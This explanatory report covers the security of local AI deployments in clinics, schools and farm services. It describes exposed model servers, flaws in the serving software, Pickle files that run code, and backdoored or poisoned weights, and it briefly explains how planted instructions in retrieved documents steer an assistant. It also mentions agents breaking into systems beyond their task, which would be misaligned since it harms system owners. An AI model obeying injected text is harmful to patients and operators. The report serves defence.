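# Security of Decentralised AI in Health, Education and Agriculture Services

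## What a decentralised AI deployment consists of

Decentralised AI means running AI models on many small machines close to the people who use them, instead of in a few large data centres. The machine may be a health worker's phone, a small computer in a school office or a box that reads soil sensors at the edge of a field. Engineers also call this edge AI. In *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives the everyday examples of a phone that recognises its wake word and a wearable that flags an abnormal signal, both without waiting for an answer from elsewhere.

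Clinics, schools and farm-advice services have begun to adopt such systems, and these fields are receiving money for AI of all kinds. According to Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026), the Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, with roughly 40 percent for health care, 40 percent for education and the rest for agriculture and digital infrastructure. Some of this will pay for models in distant data centres. For example, the foundation's partnership with the AI company Anthropic includes credits for Claude, which Anthropic runs in the cloud. It is unclear how much will go to models on local machines.

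A node is a device or small server that runs an AI model at a local site. All the nodes of one programme or authority form its fleet, and the body responsible for a node, such as a clinic, a school district or a ministry, is its operator. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can reach or influence the system, and it grows when an operator replaces one guarded data centre with hundreds of nodes in ordinary buildings. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, attribute the difficulty of securing such systems to five features: the nodes are scattered, have little computing power, are physically accessible to strangers, lose their connections, and differ in hardware and software. Weak processors leave little capacity for heavy encryption, and mixed hardware means that a single patch may not fit every machine. The chapter is a survey that lists weak points well but is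 a poor guide to how often each one fails.

### The path of a request

A nurse in a rural clinic who wants to know whether a child with malaria may take a certain fever medicine might type the question, speak it or photograph the packet. On a farm, the input may instead come from a moisture probe that sends a reading every few minutes. A separate recognition model must turn speech into text before the main model can use it, and the quality of these models varies widely by language. Observer reports that Bill Gates puts the error rate of leading systems below 6 percent in English and above 60 percent in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. An attacker can target the input alone, and Sen and Dasgupta describe false sensor readings and replayed data packets that lead an intact model to a wrong result.

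The next component is the device, which has an operating system, storage and firmware, the built-in code that starts the hardware. Firmware often goes unpatched for years because nobody sees it. Anyone who picks up the device also gets the data stored on it, which may include the nurse's earlier questions and the names of her patients.

On a phone, the app usually contains the code that runs the model. On a shared machine, a separate model server, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, loads the model into memory and answers requests from other programs. An operator can set the server to accept requests from its own machine only or from the whole network. Opening it to the network lets ten members of staff share one computer, but everyone else on that network can also use the server unless access requires a login.

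The server loads a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The size of this file determines what hardware can run the model. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compressing it to 4 bits loses some accuracy but allows it to run on a cheap computer. Most operators will start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download and run. Their choice may narrow, since the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), though the number of open models could still be growing.

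A technician cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on, by reading the numbers in its weights file. The operator therefore depends on provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of where the file came from and how its makers produced it.

Answering the nurse's question requires the national treatment guideline, which may not have been in the model's training data or which the model may reproduce incorrectly. Retrieval addresses this by using a search program to pick the passages closest to the question from a folder of documents and add them to the model's input with the question. The model processes this input as one continuous text, with no firm barrier between the nurse's words and those of the documents. This makes prompt injection possible, where text or images make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the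 operator's.

The last part of a deployment is the connected systems, such as the patient record, the medicine stock, a school's marks or an irrigation pump. A language model by itself only produces text. With tool calling, part of that text takes a fixed form, such as a function name and a patient number, and the software around the model runs the function. A careful operator puts a mediator between the model and the connected systems. The mediator is ordinary software that decides which requested actions to allow.

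How far such a connection reaches depends on the system at the other end. In Rwanda, more than 54,000 community health workers carry smartphones with an electronic record system, according to allAfrica's *How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths*. Health centres can open the records these workers collect, hospitals monitor their catchment areas, and the minister of state for health describes scanning the entire country from his office. This is ordinary record software, but an AI node that logged in to a similar system would have access to everything its account could open. If an operator gave the node a broad account for convenience, a tablet in one clinic would give access to the records of many.

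Many nodes lack some of these parts. A program that classifies photographs of leaves as healthy or diseased, for example, has weights and a device but uses no documents or tools. In the same report, the World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts instead of writing. Prompt injection is of little concern for such nodes, but false sensor data and tampered weights matter as much as they do elsewhere.

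### Updates and shared training

Each node also has an update channel, through which new software, weights and documents arrive. This may be an app store, a ministry server or a technician with a memory stick. Attackers value the channel because one successful attack on it can spread to every node that trusts it. Sen and Dasgupta warn that this can happen when update servers are compromised or when nodes accept updates without checking who signed them. The danger is greatest in a monoculture, where many sites rely on the same model or software, so one flaw affects them all. However, a small team of technicians can maintain one configuration far more easily than twenty different ones.

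Known flaws stay open on a node until it is updated. The patch window is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its repair on a given node. A slow connection lengthens this window, since a 4-gigabyte weights file takes about four and a half hours to download at 2 megabits per second, if the connection holds. After an update, an operator can check what a distant node is running through attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence of which software a device has started, but many of the smallest devices lack the hardware for it.

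Some sites also train a model together. In federated learning, sites share model updates instead of raw data. A coordinator, perhaps a ministry or a university, sends the current model to each site. Each site trains it further on its own records and sends back only the change in the weights. The coordinator combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the round begins again. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average:

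new weights = old weights + (n₁/N)·Δ₁ + (n₂/N)·Δ₂ + … + (n_K/N)·Δ_K

Here K is the number of sites, Δ₁ is the change that site 1 proposes, n₁ is the number of records site 1 trained on and N is the total number of records across all sites. If 20 clinics hold equal numbers of records, each clinic's change is multiplied by 1/20 before it is added to the shared model. If one clinic holds half of all the records, its change is multiplied by 1/2.

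The appeal of this arrangement is that the records never leave the clinic. However, it opens a new route for poisoning, the corruption of the data or updates from which a model learns, because the coordinator cannot check the records behind an unusual update. It also does not guarantee privacy. Sen and Dasgupta cite experiments in which researchers reconstructed training images and text from the shared updates alone.

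### Four arrangements and who controls them

The parts of a deployment can be in different places and controlled by different people. Most deployments that a clinic, school or farm-advice service is likely to encounter use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who controls the machine | Who controls the model and its updates | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
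| Fully on the device | Phone, tablet or sensor box | The user, or the service that lent the device | Usually the app's publisher | Nothing, unless the app synchronises |
| One server per site | A small computer in the building | The operator | The operator | Nothing in normal use |
| Local with cloud support | A small model on site, a larger one in a data centre | The operator on site, the provider in the data centre | The operator for the small model, the provider for the large one | Every request that the site forwards |
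| Federated | On site | Each site | The coordinator, with contributions from every site | Changes to the weights |

When a model runs entirely on the device, the operator has the least work and the least control. The publisher decides which weights the app contains and when they change, and a health worker who uses a private phone may postpone an update indefinitely. With one server per site, the operator controls nearly everything but must also do the jobs that a cloud company would otherwise do, such as closing network ports, replacing failing disks and detecting break-ins. A shortage of technicians does the most harm in this arrangement.

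In local AI with cloud support, a small model on site handles routine questions and a rule sends harder ones to a provider's larger model, so control of a request can pass from the site to the provider partway through. The rule deserves as much attention as passwords do, because it determines which patient details leave the building. It also affects how much harm an attacker can do by cutting the connection, since a service that has come to depend on the larger model without anyone noticing will fail or degrade.

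Federated learning is a way of training a model, so a site can combine it with any of the other three. Control is shared awkwardly, because no clinic can see what the others contributed and the coordinator cannot see the records, yet every clinic uses the resulting model.

### Why public services run models locally

Poor connectivity is the most obvious reason to decentralise AI. UNDP cites figures from the UN's International Telecommunication Union showing that 83 percent of urban residents used the internet in 2024, compared with 48 percent of rural residents. The World Bank (2026) reported on 4 August that more than two-thirds of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable internet access, so an AI tutor that needs the cloud for every response would not work reliably in most of them.

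The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which this release accompanied, is the Bank's first full assessment of AI in developing economies. It advises countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages, institutions and data, and only later, if at all, build frontier models of their own. Much of the hoped-for benefit depends on small AI, the report's term for low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where electricity, computing power and internet access are limited.

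Small AI and local AI overlap, but the difference between them matters greatly for security. A farmer who calls an AI advice line on a basic phone needs very little connectivity, but the phone cannot run the model, so the model must run on a server elsewhere. This counts as a cloud service, whatever its cost. The World Bank shows that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, so much of small AI will probably be centralised in this way.

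UNDP also gives cost as a reason to run models locally. Public services tend to make many small requests, and a charge for each one adds up, whereas each extra request to a model on the device costs little more than the electricity. The saving is partial because someone must still buy, repair and secure the machine, usually from a different budget than the one that paid the cloud bill.

Local processing also affects control over data. According to UNDP, it can reduce the amount of raw information that leaves a clinic or town hall, and it lets an institution choose where its records reside. Data that stays on site is safe from a breach at the cloud provider but exposed to anyone who steals the computer, so whether local processing is the better choice for protecting data depends on how secure the building is.

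A node that runs its model locally keeps working when the network fails, which matters a great deal to a clinic at night. It still needs power, though, and nearly one-third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, according to the World Bank, so a battery may do more to keep the service running there than a better model.

The World Bank is also concerned about dependence on a few suppliers, noting that a small number of companies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. Running an open-weight model on a local server gives some protection, since the model's maker cannot switch it off or raise its price. The operator still relies on that maker, or an equally capable one, for the next version.

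However, according to the same report, governments in developing countries name both skills and connectivity as main obstacles to using AI on the front line of public services. Running a model locally reduces the need for connectivity but increases the need for skills, because each site then has a computer system to defend. For a service with few technical staff, this is the strongest argument for staying with the cloud where a decent connection exists.

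### Deployments in health, education and agriculture

PlantVillage Nuru, a smartphone app for crop diagnosis, is the clearest agricultural example of a fully local tool. Farmers and advisers use it in the field to identify symptoms of disease without an internet connection. UNDP relies on a description that the app's researchers published in 2020, which is good evidence of the design but weak evidence of how many farmers use it in 2026. Other farm tools need far more computing power than a phone has. Google, with the Gates Foundation, is mapping the boundaries of small plots from satellite images at sub-metre resolution, which probably requires large central computers even if farmers receive the resulting advice on a phone.

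For health, the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) gives the example of handheld devices that support screening for tuberculosis without constant broadband. These are in demand because the global shortage of radiologists hits lower-income countries hardest. The wording implies that the devices can screen patients offline, though they may still send results, and presumably receive updates, when a connection is available. That would make this a local deployment with an intermittent connection, which an attacker could still use.

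Education deployments are harder to classify. The same brief reports that lightweight AI tutors produce learning gains comparable to an additional year of schooling, but it does not name a product or state where the models run. The location matters because an online chat service leaves pupils' conversations with its provider, whereas a tutor that runs on a school tablet keeps them on the device.

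The best-known health programme, Horizon 1000, is at an early stage. In *Horizon 1000* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 January that it and the Gates Foundation would together commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. The programme aims to reach 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Its tools are meant to help health workers navigate complex guidelines and reduce their paperwork. The Associated Press, which spoke to a Rwandan health ministry official two days later, reported in *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026) that the first test would take place in more than 50 clinics.

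Progress since then is hard to judge from public reports. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), a July reprint from the Kigali newspaper *The New Times*, reported that deployment of the tools was still planned. Observer's account in October described the programme as starting with a pilot in Rwanda and repeated the 2028 goal. None of these sources gives the number of clinics where staff use the tools today, so 1,000 remains a target and 50 a stated intention.

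OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify where the models will run. A cloud-dependent design is likely because OpenAI offers its strongest models as cloud services, and the obstacles that observers raised at the launch are consistent with this. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, pointed to unreliable electricity and internet, and to maintenance costs that stretched health systems may struggle to cover once the initial funding runs out. Audace Niyonkuru, who heads the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools without Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, would pose a serious barrier to effective care.

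### Who attacks, and for what

Criminals can make money from a clinic by locking its server and demanding a ransom, by blackmailing people with patient records, or by using a stolen login to get into a ministry's larger systems. Or they may just want the computer, since a machine powerful enough to run a model for a school can run one for someone else at the school's expense.

Insiders already have the access that outside attackers must steal. Firewalls do not stop a clerk who looks up a neighbour's test results or a former technician whose password still works. Insiders act for personal reasons, such as curiosity, a grudge, a better mark for a nephew or a payment from someone outside.

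A state wants information about a population or the ability to disrupt services when it chooses. It can wait, and an intruder who plans to stay for years avoids the visible damage that exposes a criminal. One farm-advice centre is hardly worth a state's effort, but the update channel of a national fleet might be.

Curious users are the most numerous and mostly mean no harm. A pupil tries to talk the school's AI tutor out of its restrictions, or a farm adviser removes a lock from the phone to install a game. They want to see whether it works. They cause damage when a trick spreads through a school in an afternoon, or when the removed lock protected the stored data.

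Automated AI agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions, such as scanning a network, testing passwords and writing code to exploit the weaknesses it finds. Someone may direct an agent to attack a system, or an agent given a harmless task may break into one along the way because its instructions and controls didn't rule this out. In both cases, each attempt takes less human effort. A human attacker might not bother with a village clinic, but an agent can try ten thousand addresses in turn, so being small and obscure protects a clinic much less.

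### An invented district

In an invented example, a district has 200 nodes, one at each of 60 clinics, 100 schools and 40 farm-advice centres, and three technicians look after them.

The farm-advice centres use tablets that diagnose crop disease entirely on the device. Each school has one server running an AI tutor, which pupils reach over the school's own network. Each clinic also has a server, which retrieves treatment guidelines, connects to patient records, and passes difficult questions to a cloud model when the link allows. Twenty of the clinics also train a model together by federated learning.

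Of the 200 nodes, 120 are online daily, 50 weekly and 30 monthly. If the technicians release a repair over the network, 60 percent of the nodes can have it within a day and 85 percent within a week. The remaining 30 nodes may run the faulty software for up to a month.

The alternative is to drive to the nodes. If a visit takes half a working day including travel, the three technicians would spend a full week visiting those 30 nodes and nearly seven weeks visiting all 200.

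## Model servers left open to the network

In the invented district, the 160 servers in clinics and schools must accept requests from other machines, because nurses and pupils use them from their own devices. A few lines of configuration determine whether strangers can send requests too.

### How a server becomes reachable

A model server listens for requests at a network address and a port, a number that identifies which program on the computer a message is for. Ollama uses port 11434. According to its documentation, it listens by default only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so only programs on the same machine can use it, and the OLLAMA_HOST setting changes this address. If a technician sets it to 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of the machine's addresses, the server answers requests on every network the machine has joined.

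Who can then reach the server depends on the network. A computer in a school usually has a private address that works only inside the building, so pupils and visitors on the school's Wi-Fi can reach the server but people elsewhere can't, unless the router forwards the port. A rented machine in a data centre usually has a public address that any computer on the internet can contact, so that one setting is enough to expose the server unless a firewall blocks the port.

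Ollama doesn't require a login for its local interface. That is reasonable when only its own machine can reach it, but changing the address it listens on doesn't add a login, as the hosting company centron points out in *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026). Any outsider who can reach the interface can then ask the models questions, and can also download, create, copy and delete models.

Some operators expose a server without changing the setting. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, point out that the official Ollama package for Docker, a tool that runs programs in ready-made containers, opens the port on all addresses when a technician follows the standard instructions. This may explain why the data-security company Cyera wrote in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that Ollama listens on all addresses by default, which is true of the Docker package but not of an ordinary installation.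 The server that comes with llama.cpp also has no login by default and typically listens on all addresses, according to Cyera's Tokarev and Itach (2026) in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*.

### What the scans found

*Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026 by security researchers at SentinelLABS, describes a 293-day search for Ollama servers conducted with Censys, a firm that scans the public internet. The search recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, though the hosts were not all online at once. About 23,000 of them (13 percent) appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76 percent of the observations, while 36 percent appeared only once. The 23,000 figure is the better estimate of how many servers an attacker could rely on finding.

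More than 48 percent of the hosts advertised tool calling. A host can do this with no tools connected, because the tools belong to the software around the model. The scan therefore does not establish how many servers used tools, and SentinelLABS goes further than the data when it takes the figure as a sign of systems connected to other software.

The hosts were scattered but ran similar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families, in that order, under every weighting the researchers used. A 4-bit compression format named Q4_K_M was present on 48 percent of hosts, and 4-bit formats, which suit cheap hardware, made up 72 percent of all formats observed. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how Q4_K_M models handle certain text could affect a large part of these servers at once, though it doesn't report finding such a flaw.

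The study cannot show how many of the hosts belong to clinics, schools or farm-advice services. A scan identifies a host by its address, and the registration record for that address often names only an internet provider. SentinelLABS could not determine even the type of network for 16 to 19 percent of hosts. An outside scan also misses servers that are open only to a building's own Wi-Fi, which is probably the more common mistake in schools.

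Xu and colleagues scanned the whole internet daily for the year to February 2026, with similar results. They found open servers at 152,137 addresses in total but at only 13,254 on an average day, and 26.4 percent of the addresses appeared on only one day. The daily number grew by 53 percent over the year. They checked only port 11434, so they missed servers on other ports, where an earlier one-day snapshot, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), had found more than a quarter of instances.

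Censys also showed how decoys inflate such counts. It first found 21,100 hosts. It then removed those running more than 45 services, which were probably decoys that researchers had set up to watch attackers, and had 10,600 left. About 1,500 of these answered at least one of two test questions.

Benjamin Marr of the security company Intruder ran a similar test in 2026. His *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes picking out host names that suggest AI, such as those that begin with "ai." or "llm.", and sending the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers. Of these, 1,652, or 31 percent, answered without asking for a login. The rest were not necessarily safe, because Marr had chosen servers that listed a model to him, a stranger, and a server can fail to answer because it is slow or short of memory. Marr sees an upward trend from the 18 percent in a Cisco scan of September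 2025, but the two samples differ too much to establish one.

Some of the answers suggested medical use. One server offered help with anxiety and sleep problems, and Marr judged that others processed sensitive medical data. He did not investigate further for ethical reasons, so it is unknown whether any clinic ran these servers. The scans provide no more direct evidence about health, education or agriculture services.

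There are several later counts. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) covers April 2026, and *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives Censys figures for July. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by the company Mysterium VPN, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports one that the security company Rapid7 made in November.

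| Date (2026) | Source | What the researchers counted | Result | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | insecurestack | Ollama hosts in the search engine Shodan | Over 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the EU | Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama |
| July | Help Net Security | Addresses running any of 44 AI products | 267,915, up from 164,088 in October 2025 | One automation tool, n8n, makes up 113,926 |
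| September | Paganini | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769, of which 2 percent had a login gate | The counting company sells privacy software |
| 10 November | Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers | 7,675, of which 4,209 showed signs of outside access | Signs come from the list of models only |

The counts of 25,000 in April and 7,675 in November used different methods, so the drop isn't evidence that operators closed their servers. Cyera's estimate of about 300,000 exposed Ollama servers is far higher than any direct count, and its advisory doesn't explain how it reached that number. Operators can conclude that at least thousands of servers are open on any given day and that strangers find many of them.

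Nearly half of the servers in the November count were in Germany, China and the United States. There is little evidence on rural clinics in poorer countries, although remote sites appear in scans of other equipment. Censys found about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control systems, roughly 70 percent of them on consumer and mobile networks, often behind cellular modems.

### What an outsider gains

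Theft of computing is the mildest and best-documented harm. Rapid7 found traces of it, including models that someone had loaded from a bare internet address. SentinelLABS points out that an attacker can use such a server to write spam, phishing messages or disinformation while the victim pays for the electricity. If the server also passes questions to a commercial cloud model, the victim may pay for that too. Marr counted 518 models that were fronts for well-known commercial ones.

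Criminals also install their own software. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (October 2026) reported on PoeLLM, malware that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked servers and uses them to find more. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen, found that most victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* notes that they did not explain how the attacker entered the Ollama servers. The case therefore shows that miners target such servers, but it is weaker evidence that they enter through open Ollama ports.

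Outsiders who use a clinic's model server can delay requests from its staff. By default, Ollama handles one request at a time for each model and lets up to 512 more wait, so a nurse's question may have to wait behind a stranger's. A cryptocurrency miner that draws an extra 200 watts around the clock uses 144 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, which a clinic running on solar panels and batteries may not have.

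Loss of private data is more serious. Marr notes that Ollama doesn't store conversations itself, so an outsider who reaches only the model server won't find past questions there. The programs connected to it hold more data. Marr found open chat programs that showed their users' past conversations, and SentinelLABS describes how a stranger could ask an exposed retrieval system to summarise internal documents. SentinelLABS also found servers with combinations of models typical of retrieval, though this doesn't prove that they were connected to any documents.

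The most serious outcome is that an outsider gains control of connected tools, which again normally requires access to the program in front of the model. Marr found more than 2,650 instances of Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, on the internet, and 92 of them were open. One had a large store of saved credentials. Flowise hid the passwords from visitors, but an outsider could still have used the tools that relied on them. In a clinic, a stranger with similar access could not read the password to the patient records but could make the assistant look up a patient. The limits that a mediator should place on tool calling matter most here.

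An outsider who can delete models from a clinic's server can stop the service, and one who can create models can save a tampered one under the name the clinic uses.

Marr's figures also suggest that default settings matter more than the care of individual operators. Open WebUI, a chat interface, normally requires each user to sign in, and only 24 of more than 12,000 instances (0.2 percent) had no login. The figure for Ollama was 31 percent.

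### Flaws in the serving software

A login doesn't protect a model server if a software flaw lets an attacker bypass it, or if the attacker is a legitimate user. In 2026, Cyera reported two sets of findings about the software that most local deployments rely on.

Cyera published the Ollama flaw CVE-2026-7482, which it calls Bleeding Llama, on 5 May. It has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. When Ollama built a model from an uploaded file, it did not check the data size given in the file. If that size was overstated, the server read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory, which might contain other users' questions, the operator's instructions to the model, and passwords or keys. The attacker could then have the server send out the result. On an open server, the attacker could do all this without logging in.

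The fix compares the stated size with the real one. The flaw affects versions before 0.17.1 (The Hacker News, *Ollama Vulnerability*, 2026). Version 0.17.1 was released on 25 February (NewMaxx, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, 2026), so operators who updated promptly were protected from this flaw more than two months before it became public. But Ollama downloads updates automatically only on Windows and macOS. On Linux, which many small servers run, someone must run the installation again. In May, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater had unfixed flaws of its own.

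Most exposed servers probably never received such a repair. Xu and colleagues followed addresses running Ollama versions with any of five earlier flaws and saw only 0.43 to 2.90 percent upgrade in place. The mix of versions improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones ran newer software.

The other findings concern llama.cpp, the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects. Tokarev and Itach presented ten flaws in it, most of them memory-handling errors, at the hackers' conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. The two most serious, with scores of 9.2, affect llama.cpp's own server when it is set to unload an idle model to save memory. A request that arrives at the wrong moment makes the server use memory it has already released. The researchers could influence the contents of that memory in about one in a hundred attempts. They had not gained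 full control of the machine, which would take further steps. Servers that don't use the idle setting are not exposed to this attack.

Many Android apps that run models offline copied sample code from the llama.cpp project. Researchers showed that a flaw in this code could let an attacker run commands with the app's permissions, including access to its private data. Phones that health workers and farm advisers carry may also be affected, because an app's publisher may have copied the code years ago. The project replaced the sample in December 2025, but the researchers consider the replacement only partly safe.

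Tokarev and Itach first reported flaws in July 2025, and the project closed several later reports without a fix. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws remained open, including the two most serious. Cyera has published its own patches for these five, but a clinic would need someone who can apply unofficial code and rebuild the program. Cyera argues in *Local AI Security Fragility* that the organisations most drawn to local models, such as healthcare providers, have the most to lose from such flaws. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but the flaws have public identifiers that anyone can check.

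### Defences and what each leaves open

Local-only binding is free and makes the model server unreachable from the network. It suits setups where the program that queries the model runs on the same machine. An operator who uses Docker must tell Docker to open the port on the local address only, since the container's own settings don't control this. The program that staff connect to remains exposed, as does any other software on the machine. Moving the server to an unusual port doesn't replace local-only binding, because scanners such as Censys check all 65,535 ports.

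If several people share the server, an authenticating gateway can check each user's login before passing requests to it. The example in Ollama's documentation for the web server Nginx forwards requests without a login or encryption, so a technician who copies it unchanged leaves the server open to anyone who can reach Nginx. A good gateway also lets ordinary users ask questions but not create or delete models. It cannot stop an insider or a thief with a valid password, and it is one more program to update. LiteLLM is itself a gateway, and PoeLLM probably got into it through a flaw for which a fix had been available since April.

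Encryption in transit stops others on the same Wi-Fi from reading questions and passwords, but by itself it doesn't restrict who can connect. An encrypted tunnel, commonly set up with WireGuard or Tailscale, also checks the device, since only machines with the right key can join. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* recommends this for people who need to reach a server from elsewhere. A stolen laptop that still holds its key can use the tunnel until someone revokes the key.

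Network separation puts the server on a part of the network that visitors' phones and other equipment cannot reach. It should also restrict outgoing connections, as Cyera recommends. Allowing the server to contact only a short list of addresses would have stopped the Bleeding Llama attack from sending stolen memory to the attacker's machine. But someone must maintain the list, and a forgotten entry can block updates. Devices inside the separated part can still attack each other.

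An operator can scan its own public addresses from outside to see what a stranger would see. These scans cost little and can find forgotten mistakes. Few operators can count on an outsider to warn them, because the records for consumer and mobile connections list the carrier rather than the operator. But a scan needs an up-to-date list of addresses, which is hard to maintain where providers change them, and it doesn't detect what is open only on the local network. A monthly scan can also miss a port that someone opened for a week.

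### One clinic server, before and after

A technician installed Ollama in Docker on one of the invented district's 60 clinic servers in January 2026, using the standard instructions, so its port is open on all of the server's network addresses. A retrieval program on the same machine finds treatment guidelines and looks up patient records, using an account that can read every record in the district. Neither program requires a login. The waiting room's Wi-Fi is on the same network as the server, and the clinic's router forwards both programs' ports so that the technician can work from the district office.

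On a visit, the technician first updates Ollama and sets it to accept connections only on the local address. The nurses' tablets connect to a gateway, which requires a personal login and an encrypted connection and passes questions to the retrieval program. He deletes the forwarding rules from the router and sets up a tunnel for his laptop. He puts the waiting room on a separate network, and the server may contact only the record system, the cloud model and the source of its updates. He also limits the records account to this clinic's patients.

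The server was open for months, so he cannot assume that nobody used it. Cyera advises operators in this position to treat the secrets on the machine as stolen, so he replaces its passwords and keys. He also checks the list of models for any he didn't install. If he found signs of outside software such as a miner, he would wipe the machine and start again.

| Who tries to get in | Before | After |
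|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Can use the model and look up records across the district | Finds no open port |
| Visitor on the waiting-room Wi-Fi | The same | Cannot reach the server |
| Person with a tablet but no login | The same | The gateway refuses |
| Thief with a nurse's unlocked tablet | The same | Can look up this clinic's patients until someone closes the account |
| Someone who plants instructions in a document | Can steer the assistant | Can still steer it, but within a narrower account |

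If the work fits into the half-day visit assumed earlier, the three technicians need two full weeks to cover all 60 clinics. They can do later checks through the tunnel. However, an expired certificate or a forgotten password can lock a nurse out at night, so the clinic needs the login details for a spare account in a sealed envelope and somebody who answers the phone.

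## Tampered model files and poisoned training data

Closing a clinic server's ports stops strangers from reaching the model, but it doesn't protect the clinic if the model file was already tampered with. The technician downloaded that file, which is several gigabytes, from people he has never met, and the server will run whatever it contains.

A tampered model file can do harm in two ways. Some formats can include code that runs when someone opens the file and can take over the computer. Other files open safely, and the model works well for months, but its weights contain a backdoor. Scanning software can find a lot of hostile code, but backdoors are much harder to detect.

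### From the developer to the node

Suppose the district wants a new assistant for its clinics. A developer has trained a model on text from the web and published it on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. At 16 bits per weight, the model is too large for the clinics' computers, so the technicians look for a 4-bit version. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically publish only the full-size weights and that users rely heavily on volunteers for compressed files. Most of these files use GGUF, a format that stores the weights and settings in one file. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files, and users often took a high download count as a sign that a file was safe.

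The technicians might then add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model to a task without changing its original weights. They could train one on the district's own records or download one that someone else made.

| Stage | Who handles the model | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Documents in the training data |
| Publication | The developer and the repository | The published file, through a stolen account |
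| Compression | Often a volunteer | The weights, the settings or the file format |
| Adaptation | The operator or an adapter's author | The training examples or the adapter |
| Installation | The operator's technicians | The copy on one node or on the update server |

Poisoned training data affects every copy of a model, while a swapped file on one server affects one clinic. But tampering with a file is easier than poisoning a developer's data, which takes planning and luck. Anyone with a free account can alter a compressed model file and upload it again.

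### Files that run code

Python programmers have long saved models in a format called Pickle. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a table of numbers, but others can make Python call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. Loading a stranger's Pickle file therefore amounts to running a stranger's program with all the permissions of the person who loads it.

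Newer formats store data without instructions. A Safetensors file has a short header listing the name and size of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The program that opens it only copies them into memory. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), this design, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, prevents code execution entirely.

| Format | What the file holds | What happens when a program opens it |
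|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding the model | Python carries out the instructions, including hostile ones |
| Safetensors | A header and the numbers | The program copies the numbers into memory |
| GGUF | The numbers, settings and usually a chat template | The program copies the numbers and later runs the template for each request |

The program that reads a data-only file can still have flaws. Bleeding Llama, the Ollama flaw, arose because the server relied on a size given in a model file. Fogel and colleagues describe an earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models from Python programs. Until 2024, when the developers restricted what templates can do, a hostile template in a model file could run commands on the computer.

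The risky Pickle format remains common. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. One of these files, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. The count measures use of the format, not attacks. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the files unsafe, and Qin and colleagues treated files from that group as false alarms. However, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* cites an earlier scan that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts.

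*PickleBall* (2025) notes that when a publisher converts a model to Safetensors, the Pickle version often stays in the same repository. This leaves a risk, because a loading program set up years ago may still choose the older file. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month.

A technician who needs a Pickle model can scan it first, but the scanners make many mistakes. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised a false alarm on 177 of 706 harmless models. A team of three will soon stop reading warnings that are wrong that often. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of an attack that Qin and colleagues discovered. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in a test and raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. They assembled the test themselves, so these results need independent confirmation.

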